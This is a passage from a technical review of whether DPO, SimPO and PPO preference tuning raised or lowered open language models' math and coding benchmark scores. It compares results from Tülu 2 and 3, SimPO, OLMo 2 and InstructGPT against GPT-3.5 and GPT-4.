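| Zephyr 7B | DPO | 29.3 | 5.0 | 7.34 |
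| Starling 7B | Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | 46.3 | 21.5 | 8.09 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | DPO | 50.6 | 25.9 | 8.30 |
| DeepSeek 67B Chat | DPO | 70.7 | 41.0 | not reported |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | DPO and PPO | 71.3 | 43.4 | 8.61 |

Starling and Mixtral repeat the pattern of 2023. Both beat GPT-3.5 on MT-Bench but trailed it by 26 to 31 points on HumanEval and 12 to 16 on MATH. Their MT-Bench lead also depends on the version of GPT-3.5. The 7.94 they beat matches the score Ivison and colleagues measured for the March 2023 version, while the June version's 8.39 would put GPT-3.5 ahead of both. Qwen1.5 beats either version, although the Qwen team warns that MT-Bench scores vary noticeably.

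DeepSeek 67B and Qwen1.5 had nearly caught up with GPT-3.5 in coding. They trailed it by about 6 points on HumanEval, which is within the margin of error for a benchmark of 164 problems. They trailed GPT-4 by about 14 points.

Yuan and colleagues tested the open models themselves but copied the scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from earlier publications, and the choice of publication greatly affects the comparison. Fu and colleagues took a figure of 48.1% for GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, which would make Qwen1.5 seem 23 points ahead. *OpenCodeInterpreter* (2024) gives 72.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, close to the 76.2% in *DeepSeek-Coder*, so the higher figures are the fairer comparison for early 2024. The "GPT-4" score probably comes from the 85.4% that *OpenCodeInterpreter* gives for GPT-4 Turbo, a later and faster model.

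### Did the open models pass GPT-3.5 on MATH?

In the April 2024 table, Qwen1.5 is ahead of GPT-3.5 on MATH by 5.6 points and DeepSeek 67B by 3.2. With 5,000 problems, these differences are too large to be chance, but they may come from the test conditions. Yuan and colleagues had each open model solve the problems once in words and once by writing a program, and reported the better of the two scores.

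*DeepSeekMath* (2024) reports MATH scores separately for models reasoning in words alone and models writing programs. In words alone, DeepSeek 67B scored 32.6%, GPT-3.5 scored 34.1%, and Qwen 72B, the predecessor of Qwen1.5, scored 35.2%. These scores are too close to rank. The best open chat models had therefore reached GPT-3.5's level on MATH by early 2024, but their lead over it depended on writing programs.

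GPT-4's score also needs correcting. Yuan and colleagues list it as 69.7%, but *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification* (2023) reports that score for a version of GPT-4 that could run Python while it worked, and 42.2% for GPT-4 without that tool. The 28.7-point gap between GPT-4 and DeepSeek 67B in Yuan and colleagues' table is therefore too large.

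*DeepSeekMath* reports smaller gaps when both models are tested under the same conditions. Using words alone, GPT-4 scored 52.9% and DeepSeek 67B scored 32.6%, a gap of 20.3 points. When both used programs, GPT-4 scored 69.7% and DeepSeek 67B scored 51.1%, a gap of 18.6 points.

### Larger gaps on harder problems

DeepSeek 67B Chat was tested on an easier and a harder benchmark in both math and coding. The math scores below are for reasoning in words and come from *DeepSeekMath*. The coding scores come from Yuan and colleagues.

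| Test (scores from early 2024) | DeepSeek 67B Chat | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | DeepSeek's score as a share of GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.1 | 80.8 | 92.0 | 91% |
| MATH | 32.6 | 34.1 | 52.9 | 62% |
| HumanEval, pass@1 | 70.7 | 76.8 | 85.4 | 83% |
| LeetCode contests | 20.0 | 23.3 | 41.8 | 48% |

The LeetCode test has 180 problems from programming contests held between July 2023 and January 2024. DeepSeek's researchers collected them for *DeepSeek-Coder* and wrote about 100 test cases for each. They chose recent contests so that the problems would be unlikely to appear in any model's training data. Some may have appeared anyway, since GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek's own models did better on the problems from July and August.

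DeepSeek 67B was within 8 points of GPT-4 on GSM8K but 20 points behind on MATH. In coding, it was 15 points behind on HumanEval and 22 behind on LeetCode. A small gap on an easy test like GSM8K can hide a large difference in ability, because both models already solve most of the problems.

The pattern is weaker in comparisons with GPT-3.5. DeepSeek 67B solved only six fewer LeetCode problems than GPT-3.5, a difference that could be due to chance. The smaller open models fell further behind on LeetCode. Mixtral's HumanEval score was about two-thirds of GPT-3.5's, but it solved 5.6% of the LeetCode problems, about a quarter as many as GPT-3.5. Zephyr solved 2.2%, or four problems.

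Open models specialized in coding or math came closer to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than open general chat models did. *DeepSeek-Coder* reports that a 33-billion-parameter coding model scored 27.8% on LeetCode, slightly above GPT-3.5. Yuan and colleagues found that the same model scored only 20.2% on MATH. In *DeepSeekMath*, a 7-billion-parameter math model scored 51.7% on MATH reasoning only in text, which matches GPT-4 within the margin of error.

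By June 2024, open models specialized for coding had nearly caught up with GPT-4 as well. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) reports that DeepSeek's new 236-billion-parameter coding model scored 43.4% on LiveCodeBench, another test built from competitive programming problems, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 45.7%. Llama 3 70B Instruct, Meta's general chat model at the time, scored 28.7%.

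## Did DPO on chat preferences raise or lower math and coding scores?

Measuring DPO's effect requires testing the same model before and after it, because the gap between a model's scores and GPT-3.5's doesn't show how much preference tuning contributed. Researchers ran such tests on about a dozen open models between 2023 and 2025, and their results conflict. Changes on GSM8K ranged from a gain of nearly 10 points to a loss of 19. Coding scores changed much less, except after training on a few datasets.

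### Tülu 2 before and after DPO

Ivison and colleagues tested all three sizes of Tülu 2 on both sides of the DPO stage, which used UltraFeedback.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34.0 → 34.5 | 46.0 → 49.5 | 73.0 → 71.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 48.5 → 45.5 | 49.5 → 49.4 | 68.4 → 66.0 |
| HumanEval, pass@10 | 36.9 → 40.0 | 49.0 → 48.9 | 68.5 → 68.9 |
| AlpacaEval | 73.9 → 85.1 | 78.9 → 89.5 | 86.6 → 95.1 |

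The GSM8K scores seem to come from 200 questions. If so, the gains at 7B and 13B amount to one and seven more correct answers, respectively. These gains and the loss at 70B are too small to count as evidence of a change. HumanEval scores hardly changed at 13B and 70B. The 3.1-point gain at 7B is below the usual 8-point threshold, although pass@10 should vary less than a single-attempt score.

The two larger drops on BIG-Bench Hard, 2.4 and 3.0 points, are harder to attribute to chance, which would usually produce smaller changes if the team tested on all 6,511 questions. But the team may have used a subset here too, and the 13B model lost only 0.1 points.

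GPT-4's grades on MT-Bench also suggest a small loss. The math grade fell from 3.30 to 2.35 at 7B, from 3.75 to 2.95 at 13B and from 4.70 to 4.65 at 70B, and the coding grade fell at all three sizes too. Each grade is based on so few answers that any one of these falls could be luck. It is less likely that all six were, but GPT-4 graded whole answers and may have marked them down for something other than a wrong result.

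Ivison and colleagues concluded that DPO did not significantly change the models' capabilities. Their math and coding scores fit that conclusion, but would also fit a gain or loss of a few points. On HumanEval, DPO neither caused nor closed the 70B model's gap with the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which was 19.5 points before DPO and 19.1 points afterwards.

### Nine methods on four starting models

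Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, reported much larger losses in math. SimPO, their variant of DPO, drops the reference model and compares the two answers by their average log-probability per token. They tested it against DPO and seven other methods on four starting models.

Two of the starting models were Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B after SFT on Zephyr's dialogues, and Meng and colleagues trained these on UltraFeedback. The other two were Mistral AI's and Meta's own Instruct versions, which had already gone through unpublished assistant training. For the Instruct models, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but replaced the answers. Each model wrote five answers per prompt, and the ranking model PairRM picked the best as the chosen answer and the worst as the rejected one.

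The table lists GSM8K scores on the full test, with five worked examples in the prompt. Four of the methods add a term to the loss that trains the model to imitate the chosen answer, as in SFT.

| Method | Imitation term | Mistral 7B SFT | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B SFT | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | | 28.1 | 40.5 | 46.3 | 68.7 |
| DPO | no | 21.8 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 49.8 |
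| R-DPO | no | 18.1 | 37.0 | 39.3 | 43.9 |
| SimPO | no | 22.2 | 35.3 | 31.5 | 50.7 |
| IPO | no | 27.1 | 39.4 | 22.7 | 58.2 |
| KTO | no | 38.5 | 38.8 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| RRHF | yes | 4.8 | 37.8 | 44.3 | 66.1 |
| SLiC-HF | yes | 33.7 | 39.7 | 48.8 | 66.6 |
| CPO | yes | 33.1 | 38.7 | 46.9 | 67.4 |
| ORPO | yes | 42.2 | 36.9 | 50.0 | 64.6 |

After DPO, Llama 3 Instruct's correct answers fell from 906 out of 1,319 to 657, a loss of 18.9 points. Mistral Instruct answered two fewer questions correctly. The SFT models lost 6.4 and 7.7 points, well beyond the about 2.7 points needed to distinguish a difference from noise on the full test.

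Other methods usually lowered scores too. Of the 36 runs in the table, 29 ended below their starting point, and the seven that ended above it all began from an SFT model. The largest gains were on Mistral SFT, where ORPO added 14.0 points and KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, added 10.4. The ORPO model also gained 3 points on MMLU, where no other method gained even one, so its run may have differed in more than the loss function.

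On both Llama models, all four methods with an imitation term kept more math skill than any of the five without one, but they improved chat less. Meng and colleagues measured chat quality with AlpacaEval 2, a newer version of the test that compares answers with GPT-4 Turbo's and corrects for length. Across the nine methods on Llama 3 Instruct, the rank correlation between the AlpacaEval 2 and GSM8K scores is −0.85. This suggests a trade-off, though not a universal one, since DPO raised Mistral Instruct from 17.1% to 26.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with almost no loss in math.

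DPO also lowered scores specifically on problems that require worked solutions. It changed the four models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, by at most 1.6 points. An average over several tests can therefore hide a loss in math. Mistral SFT's average over six tests rose from 57.3 to 59.2 after DPO because a 12.7-point gain on TruthfulQA outweighed the drop on GSM8K. None of the six tests measured coding.

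Meng and colleagues later repeated the Llama 3 Instruct runs, using a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, to choose the preference pairs. The GSM8K score after DPO was 54.5%, up from 49.8% in the earlier runs. This was still 14.2 points below the score before DPO, so poor labels can explain only part of the loss.

### Which preference datasets hurt coding?

The broadest evidence on coding comes from a 2024 experiment in which Ivison and colleagues started from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 and ran DPO on 14 preference datasets, one at a time. Their reasoning score averages GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard. Their coding score averages pass@10 on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add more unit tests per problem to HumanEval and MBPP.

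| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Pairs | Reasoning | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu 2 13B after SFT) | | | 47.8 | 45.1 |
| PRM800K | People | 6,949 | 49.7 | 46.6 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 48.2 | 46.5 |
| UltraFeedback, overall grade | AI | 60,908 | 48.8 | 46.5 |
| Capybara | AI | 7,563 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| Orca Pairs | AI | 12,859 | 46.8 | 46.0 |
| UltraFeedback, average of separate grades | AI | 60,908 | 50.9 | 45.9 |
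| Chatbot Arena 2023 | People | 20,465 | 50.2 | 45.9 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 46.0 | 43.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | AI | 19,465 | 49.1 | 43.4 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | People | 9,686 | 47.6 | 43.3 |
| Nectar | AI | 180,099 | 47.8 | 43.2 |
| SHP-2 | Votes on web posts | 500,000 | 47.7 | 40.3 |
| StackExchange | Votes on web posts | 500,000 | 46.8 | 39.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | People | 34,269 | 50.4 | 37.7 |

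Reasoning scores changed by −1.8 to +3.1 points. GSM8K makes up half of this score and again seems to use 200 questions, so a change would have to be at least 3.5 points to stand out from noise. No dataset clearly raised or lowered reasoning scores.

The coding results are different. With two tests of this size, a change must be roughly 4 to 5 points to be distinguishable from noise, or somewhat less because each problem gets several attempts. None of the seven gains comes near that, including the one from PRM800K, which contains pairs of correct and incorrect math solutions rather than chat data. The losses from Chatbot Arena 2024 (7.4 points) and StackExchange (5.5) pass the threshold, and the loss from SHP-2 (4.8) is borderline.

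StackExchange's place near the bottom is surprising because the network includes Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Users may vote for an answer because it is early, thorough or amusing, as well as because its code works. The amount of data probably mattered too. When Ivison and colleagues cut StackExchange to 60,908 pairs, the drop in coding score shrank from 5.5 points to 2.7.

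The same cut had the opposite effect on Nectar, where the coding score was 39.0 with a third of the pairs and 43.2 with the full set. The two versions of Chatbot Arena also affected coding differently, although both contain votes by visitors to the same website and Ivison and colleagues filtered them in the same way. The 2023 version left coding unchanged, while the 2024 version produced the largest loss of all. Reasoning rose by about the same amount after both. A dataset's general type is therefore a poor guide to its effect on coding.

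Which models wrote the answers seems to matter less. Ivison and colleagues also trained on three sets of 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with answers from the strongest, middling and weakest models in the collection. The coding scores were 45.6, 44.5 and 45.4, all close to the starting model's score.

### Math gains with Tülu 3 and OLMo 2

The clearest improvements come from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* by Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025). They argued that DPO learns from the difference between two answers, so the chosen answer doesn't have to be better than what the model being trained can already write. To test this, they took every chosen answer from a 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and every rejected answer from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. They didn't use a judge to compare the answers, but assumed that the larger model would usually do better.

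They trained two SFT models on these pairs: an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 (the successor to Tülu 2, built on Llama 3) and OLMo 2 7B, a fully open model. For comparison, they also trained each model on the preference data that came with it. Much larger models had written many of the answers in that data, and GPT-4o had graded the answers.

| Model and preference data | MATH | GSM8K | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
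|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, SFT only | 31.2 | 76.0 | 86.2 | 79.8 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 42.6 | 83.4 | 84.4 | 81.7 |
| Tülu 3 preference data | 42.6 | 84.2 | 84.7 | 80.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B, SFT only | 25.3 | 73.5 | 70.0 | 63.8 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 30.0 | 80.6 | 72.6 | 66.6 |
| OLMo 2 preference data | 30.3 | 83.1 | 70.7 | 66.2 |

A gain of 11.4 points on MATH is far outside the margin of error. Geng and colleagues picked the best of several settings and, for their strongest Tülu 3 result, the best of five random seeds. This selection inflates the results a little, but it couldn't plausibly produce a gain this large. Coding scores did not clearly change. Tülu 3 lost 1.8 points on HumanEval and gained 1.9 on HumanEval+, which has the same problems with stricter tests.

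These results support the hypothesis more strongly on some benchmarks than on others. Although Qwen 3B is small, it scores 63.1% on MATH, twice Tülu 3's score before DPO, so its chosen answers to math problems were often better than Tülu's own. A cleaner experiment used answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen as chosen and from a 0.5-billion-parameter one as rejected. The larger model scores only 66.2% on GSM8K, but training on these pairs still raised Tülu 3's score from 76.0% to 79.8%.

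The term "chat preferences" is also debatable, because the prompts cover many kinds of request, including math problems. In one, Dani brings 30 cupcakes to a class of 24 students, a teacher and an aide, and gives each person one. The chosen answer correctly has 4 left over, while the rejected answer leaves out the two adults and gets 6. Training on pairs like this one teaches arithmetic, even though nobody sorted the pairs by correctness.

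Even with the same prompts, some pairs lowered scores. When Geng and colleagues paired answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen with answers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one, Tülu 3's average over 11 tests fell below its starting point. Both the chosen and the rejected answers in these pairs were excellent.

Geng and colleagues also ran DPO on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is closely related to the model that lost 18.9 points in the SimPO comparison. They used UltraFeedback, keeping only answers from models clearly weaker than a small Llama 3. DPO changed scores only slightly, with GSM8K going from 83.7% to 83.9%, MATH from 43.0% to 43.9% and HumanEval+ from 81.6% to 80.4%. By contrast, SFT on the chosen answers alone lowered GSM8K to 77.9% and MATH to 34.6%.

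In a broader survey, *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2025) reached a conclusion between these extremes. They evaluated DPO and its variants on 13 benchmarks and concluded that the methods improved mathematical problem-solving but did little for complex reasoning. Some of their runs skipped SFT, so the math gains in those runs can include what SFT would have taught and aren't directly comparable with the gains of a model that had already been through SFT.

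### What could explain the conflicting results?

The studies differ in several ways at once. The table lists the main DPO runs with the learning rates used or searched. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's weights.

| Starting model | Preference data | Learning rate (× 10⁻⁷) | Change on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 13B | UltraFeedback | 5 | +3.5 |
| Mistral 7B SFT | UltraFeedback | 3 to 10 | −6.4 |
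| Llama 3 8B SFT | UltraFeedback | 3 to 10 | −7.7 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Its own answers, ranked by PairRM | 3 to 10 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Its own answers, ranked by PairRM | 3 to 10 | −18.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | UltraFeedback, weaker answers only | 1 to 7 | +0.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 0.5 to 5 | +7.4 |

After users complained that the released SimPO model had become worse at math, Meng and colleagues retrained Llama 3 Instruct at three learning rates and tested the resulting models on GSM8K with no worked examples in the prompt.

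| Learning rate for SimPO | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

At the highest learning rate, the model lost 21.1 points on GSM8K. At half that rate, it lost 1.5 points, which is within the margin of error, and kept two-thirds of the chat gain. This is the best evidence for any single cause of the lower math scores, although it concerns SimPO and not DPO. Consistent with this, Geng and colleagues trained Tülu 3 with SimPO at learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁷ or less and its GSM8K score rose from 76.0% to 81.8%, so SimPO's loss function doesn't necessarily lower math scores.

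The learning rate can't be the whole explanation. Tülu 2 used a rate within the range that Meng and colleagues searched and received 12 times as many updates per preference pair as their models did, yet it showed no clear loss. It made three passes over its data in batches of 32 pairs, while Meng and colleagues made one pass in batches of 128.

Llama 3 Instruct's GSM8K score fell after preference tuning in both evaluation formats, though by different amounts. Before tuning, it scored 68.7% with five examples in the prompt and 78.5% with none. The model trained with SimPO on ArmoRM's labels seems to appear in both of Meng and colleagues' evaluations, since its AlpacaEval 2 score is 53.7% each time. It lost 13.0 points with five examples and 21.1 with none. Meng and colleagues suggest that mismatched chat templates may have contributed to the losses.

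**Preference data.** DPO runs using UltraFeedback have produced gains, losses and no change in scores, so the choice of dataset alone doesn't explain why the studies' results differ. The choice of pairs within a dataset may matter more. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) sorted pairs by how strongly the starting model already favoured one of the two answers, split them into groups and examined DPO's effect for each. The group with the weakest prior preference lowered the model's general skill by 0.08 points, while the fourth group lowered it by 0.84 with the same improvement in ranking new pairs. A large difference in length between the two answers was also a warning sign of lost skill.

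These effects are far smaller than an 18.9-point loss. But Kim and colleagues' measure averages knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, code and math, so it could change little even if one skill got much worse.

Two studies applied DPO on UltraFeedback to Llama 3 8B after different SFT. With Zephyr's dialogues as SFT data, the model lost 7.7 points on GSM8K. With the Tülu 2 data, Ivison and colleagues found that its reasoning score fell from 58.6 to 56.2 and its coding score from 56.4 to 55.6, both within the margin of error. Training on GSM8K problems during Tülu 2's SFT might make the model's math skill more robust. The two results could also be closer than they look, because the reasoning score is an average of GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard. A 4.8-point drop on GSM8K with no change on BIG-Bench Hard would produce the same 2.4-point fall.

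Google's Gemma 2 9B Instruct produced the result that is hardest to explain. Meng and colleagues trained it the same way as Llama 3 Instruct, using UltraFeedback prompts, the model's own answers and preference pairs chosen by ArmoRM. DPO raised its score from 87.4% to 88.5% on GSM8K and from 51.1% to 67.8% on AlpacaEval 2. SimPO at the highest learning rate left Gemma's GSM8K score unchanged at 87.4%, though it lowered Llama 3 Instruct's score on the same version of the test by 21.1 points. Meng and colleagues suspect an underlying difference between the two models but don't identify it. Neither Google nor Meta published its full training data, so outsiders can't easily check whether Gemma had trained on more math or whether its last round of training had made it less easily changed by further training.

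## Did PPO preserve these skills better than DPO?

PPO preserved these skills better than DPO in the closest comparison available. Ivison and colleagues ran both methods on the same starting model with the same preference pairs. PPO kept the reasoning and coding scores at or above their starting level on all five datasets, while DPO lowered at least one of the two scores on three of them. But most of PPO's lead in reasoning came from a single dataset, and one later PPO run lowered reasoning by 18 points.

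With one exception, noted below, the reward models in these studies were trained only on preference data. PPO can also use rewards based on unit tests or known answers, which is a different kind of training.

### InstructGPT's alignment tax

Before DPO existed, researchers knew that PPO could weaken a model's skills. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for SFT and ranked model answers to train the reward model used in PPO. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

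After PPO, however, the models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests. Their scores were lower on two reading comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, and on French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax, a loss of skill on other tasks caused by training a model to suit people's preferences.

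None of these tests measures programming or school mathematics. DROP comes closest, because many of its questions require counting or subtraction. For code, Ouyang and colleagues give hand-picked examples but no scores. They measured the losses against GPT-3 itself, so SFT may have caused some of them.

Their remedy was to mix pretraining into PPO. In the notation used earlier, the new goal is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \;+\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \pi_\theta(z)$$

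The first two terms are the ordinary PPO objective. In the third, $z$ is a passage of pretraining text and $\gamma$ is the term's weight. If PPO halves the probability the model gives a passage, the term falls by $0.69\,\gamma$. Training therefore pushes the model to keep predicting pretraining text well while it learns to write answers that score highly.

This version, called PPO-ptx, reduced the losses on every dataset and beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, with little change in the contractors' preferences. It still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation.

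Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, raising $\beta$ to keep the model closer to the reference model, but it worked less well. The reward dropped considerably, and the scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered, probably because the KL penalty applies only to answers the model writes for the PPO prompts and so does little to preserve skills those prompts don't require.

In Meng and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 kept more of its math skill when the training objective included a term for imitating the chosen answers. PPO-ptx adds a similar term, but for imitating ordinary text. Ivison and colleagues' PPO objective has no such term, so their results come from the reward and the KL penalty alone.

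### PPO and DPO on the same preference pairs

Ivison and colleagues started both methods from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 after SFT. They cut the larger preference datasets to 60,908 pairs. DPO trained directly on the preference pairs, while PPO used the same pairs to train a 13-billion-parameter reward model and took its prompts from them. Both methods used the same labels, but only PPO also trained on newly generated answers.

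The reasoning and coding scores are the same two-test averages as in the team's DPO experiments.

| Preference data | Reasoning, DPO | Reasoning, PPO | Coding, DPO | Coding, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu 2 13B after SFT) | 47.8 | 47.8 | 45.1 | 45.1 |
| StackExchange | 47.8 | 47.8 | 42.4 | 46.4 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 50.2 | 49.2 | 45.9 | 46.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 47.6 | 48.6 | 44.2 | 45.9 |
| Nectar | 45.8 | 51.2 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
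| UltraFeedback | 50.9 | 52.0 | 45.9 | 47.7 |

On average, PPO scored 1.3 points higher than DPO in reasoning and 2.9 points higher in coding. Compared with the SFT model, PPO raised the coding score by 1.3 points and DPO lowered it by 1.6, so more than half of the coding gap comes from DPO's decline.

Nectar is the only dataset on which PPO and DPO clearly differ in reasoning, and it also produced the largest difference in coding. Without it, PPO's average lead shrinks to 0.3 points in reasoning and 2.0 in coding.

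Ivison and colleagues report that PPO's 0.7-point lead in the average over six categories is statistically significant. For coding alone, a paired t-test on the five differences in the table gives a p-value of about 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. For reasoning alone, the p-value is 0.30. The evidence that PPO has an advantage is therefore fairly good for coding and weak for reasoning.

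The paper also gives two overall averages, 62.2 and 61.7, for what it describes as the same PPO setup on UltraFeedback, without explaining the difference. That half-point gap is nearly as large as PPO's average lead over DPO.

The results on StackExchange and Nectar help explain DPO's coding losses. Poor labels can't be the whole reason, because PPO's reward model was trained on the same labels and PPO's coding scores did not fall. PPO may have avoided the losses because it trains the model on its own answers.

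The PPO models also scored 3.4 points higher than the DPO models on AlpacaEval 2, so PPO didn't keep these skills by leaving chat behavior unchanged. Its main drawback was in truthfulness, where it scored 2.5 points lower on average.

### Did PPO models reason in writing more often?

Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO models were far more likely than DPO models to write out a chain of thought when given a math or reasoning problem, even when the prompt contained no worked examples. They suggest that this difference may explain PPO's better reasoning scores.

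Written steps can matter that much, as GPT-4's GSM8K scores with and without them showed. But Ivison and colleagues don't report how often each model wrote out its steps, or whether the PPO models still did better than the DPO models when both wrote them out.

Their reasoning tests are also poorly suited to detecting the effect, because the prompts for GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard already contain worked examples that encourage every model to write out its steps. The habit of writing out steps should make more difference when a user types in a problem without examples. This habit also doesn't readily explain the coding results, since those tests run only the finished program.

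### Larger reward models and GSM8K prompts

The size of the reward model affected GSM8K scores more than the choice between PPO and DPO did. Ivison and colleagues trained reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters and used each to tune the same 13-billion-parameter model. They also tried reward models trained on a mixture of six preference datasets, about 260,000 pairs in all.

| Reward model | Prompts for PPO | GSM8K | Coding |
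|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | | 46.0 | 45.1 |
| 13B, UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| 13B, six datasets | UltraFeedback | 51.0 | 46.8 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 58.0 | 47.3 |
| 70B, six datasets | UltraFeedback | 51.5 | 46.1 |
| 70B | GSM8K training problems | 62.0 | not reported |

If the test again had 200 questions, the rise from 46% to 53% is 14 more correct answers, which is right at the 7-point threshold. The rise from 46% to 58% is well above it. The steps from 53% to 58% and from 58% to 62% are each below it. According to the paper's abstract, PPO leads DPO in math by up to 2.5 points, or five questions, which is also below the threshold.

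The 62% in the last row needs some care, because PPO trained the model on prompts from the same collection as the test. PPO did not use the answers to these training problems, only the reward model's scores for the solutions. However, Tülu 2 had already been trained on worked solutions to the same problems during SFT.

Both reward models trained on the larger six-dataset mixture led to lower GSM8K scores than those trained on UltraFeedback alone, even though the mixture included the math solutions of PRM800K. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, did not predict this. The 13-billion-parameter mixture model had the highest RewardBench score of the four (79.8), but the language model trained with it reached only 51% on GSM8K.

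Another experiment suggests where the math gains came from. Ivison and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each test question from the SFT model, without further training, and used a reward model to pick one. GSM8K rose from 46.0% to 60.5% with the 13-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model and to 67.0% with the 70-billion-parameter one. The SFT model could therefore already write correct solutions to many problems it usually got wrong. PPO raised the score by roughly half as much as picking among 16 answers did.

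The same procedure raised the single-attempt score on HumanEval+ from 19.3% to 37.2% with the larger reward model, but the coding scores in the table hardly depend on the reward model's size. This may be partly because they are pass@10 scores, which allow ten attempts. If PPO mainly makes a model more likely to succeed on its first attempt, pass@10 will miss much of the improvement.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, also found that larger reward models help with math. Their study is the exception mentioned earlier, since its reward models learned from labels of correct and incorrect answers as well as from preferences. They ran PPO on GLM4-9B, an open 9-billion-parameter model, sampling four answers per prompt.

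| GLM4-9B | MATH | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 48.2 | 85.3 | 21.0 |
| PPO, 9B reward model | 51.4 | 85.0 | 24.0 |
| PPO, 32B reward model | 53.5 | 86.5 | 24.3 |

The gains on MATH are large enough to be meaningful on the full test of 5,000 problems, while GSM8K scores hardly changed. Most of the improvement came early in training. After that, the reward kept rising but the test scores barely did. Larger language models also gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on three reasoning tests was 4.4 points for the 9-billion-parameter language model and 1.9 for the 200-billion-parameter one. Hou and colleagues did not run DPO for comparison, and the correctness labels may account for much of the gain in math.

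### When PPO lowered math scores

PPO keeps raising the reward as training continues, even after a higher reward no longer reflects better skills. Ivison and colleagues trained their best model for three passes over the prompts instead of one. Its AlpacaEval 2 score kept improving, but its GSM8K score peaked at the end of the first pass and then fell. In some other runs, training beyond one pass made the model collapse entirely.

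Weakening the KL penalty had a similar effect. At the lowest setting, the AlpacaEval 2 score was highest and the GSM8K score had dropped. GPT-4 had graded the reward model's training data and also judges AlpacaEval 2, so a model that fits the reward more closely will tend to score well on that benchmark. Weakening the penalty did less harm with the larger reward model. The effect of a weak penalty resembles that of a high learning rate in Meng and colleagues' SimPO runs. Both methods can raise chat scores while lowering math scores if training pushes the model too far.

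Llama 3 8B had the worst result. Ivison and colleagues started from the same SFT model that they had tuned with DPO and tried several versions of PPO, all with UltraFeedback labels.

| Llama 3 8B | Reasoning | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 58.6 | 56.4 |
| DPO | 56.2 | 55.6 |
| PPO, 8B reward model | 57.0 | 55.9 |
| PPO, 70B reward model | 60.8 | 55.0 |
| PPO, 70B reward model, mixed prompts | 40.6 | 48.2 |

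PPO did about as well as DPO when the reward model was the same size as the model being trained. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, PPO scored 4.6 points higher than DPO in reasoning and matched it in coding.

The last run used a random sample of prompts from a set that combined UltraFeedback's with additional math and coding prompts. This was meant to improve math and coding, but the reasoning score fell by 18.0 points and the coding score by 8.2. Because the reasoning score is the average of GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, the scores on those two tests must have fallen by a combined 36 points.

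The mixed prompts can't be the only cause, because the same recipe and reward model had raised the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2's reasoning score from 47.8 to 53.1. Llama 3 also still worked as an assistant, scoring 10 points higher than the SFT model in instruction following. Ivison and colleagues mention only that the mixed prompts brought no improvement. With a single run, it's hard to tell whether the reward model scored Llama 3's solutions incorrectly or the training was unstable.

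### A tie in the Tülu 3 tests

Tülu 3 compared the two methods again and found no advantage for PPO. In an early test with UltraFeedback, the SFT model averaged 55.7 across a range of benchmarks. Ordinary DPO brought the average to 55.2, and PPO to 54.5 or 55.5, depending on the KL penalty. A version of DPO that corrects for answer length did best, at 57.3.

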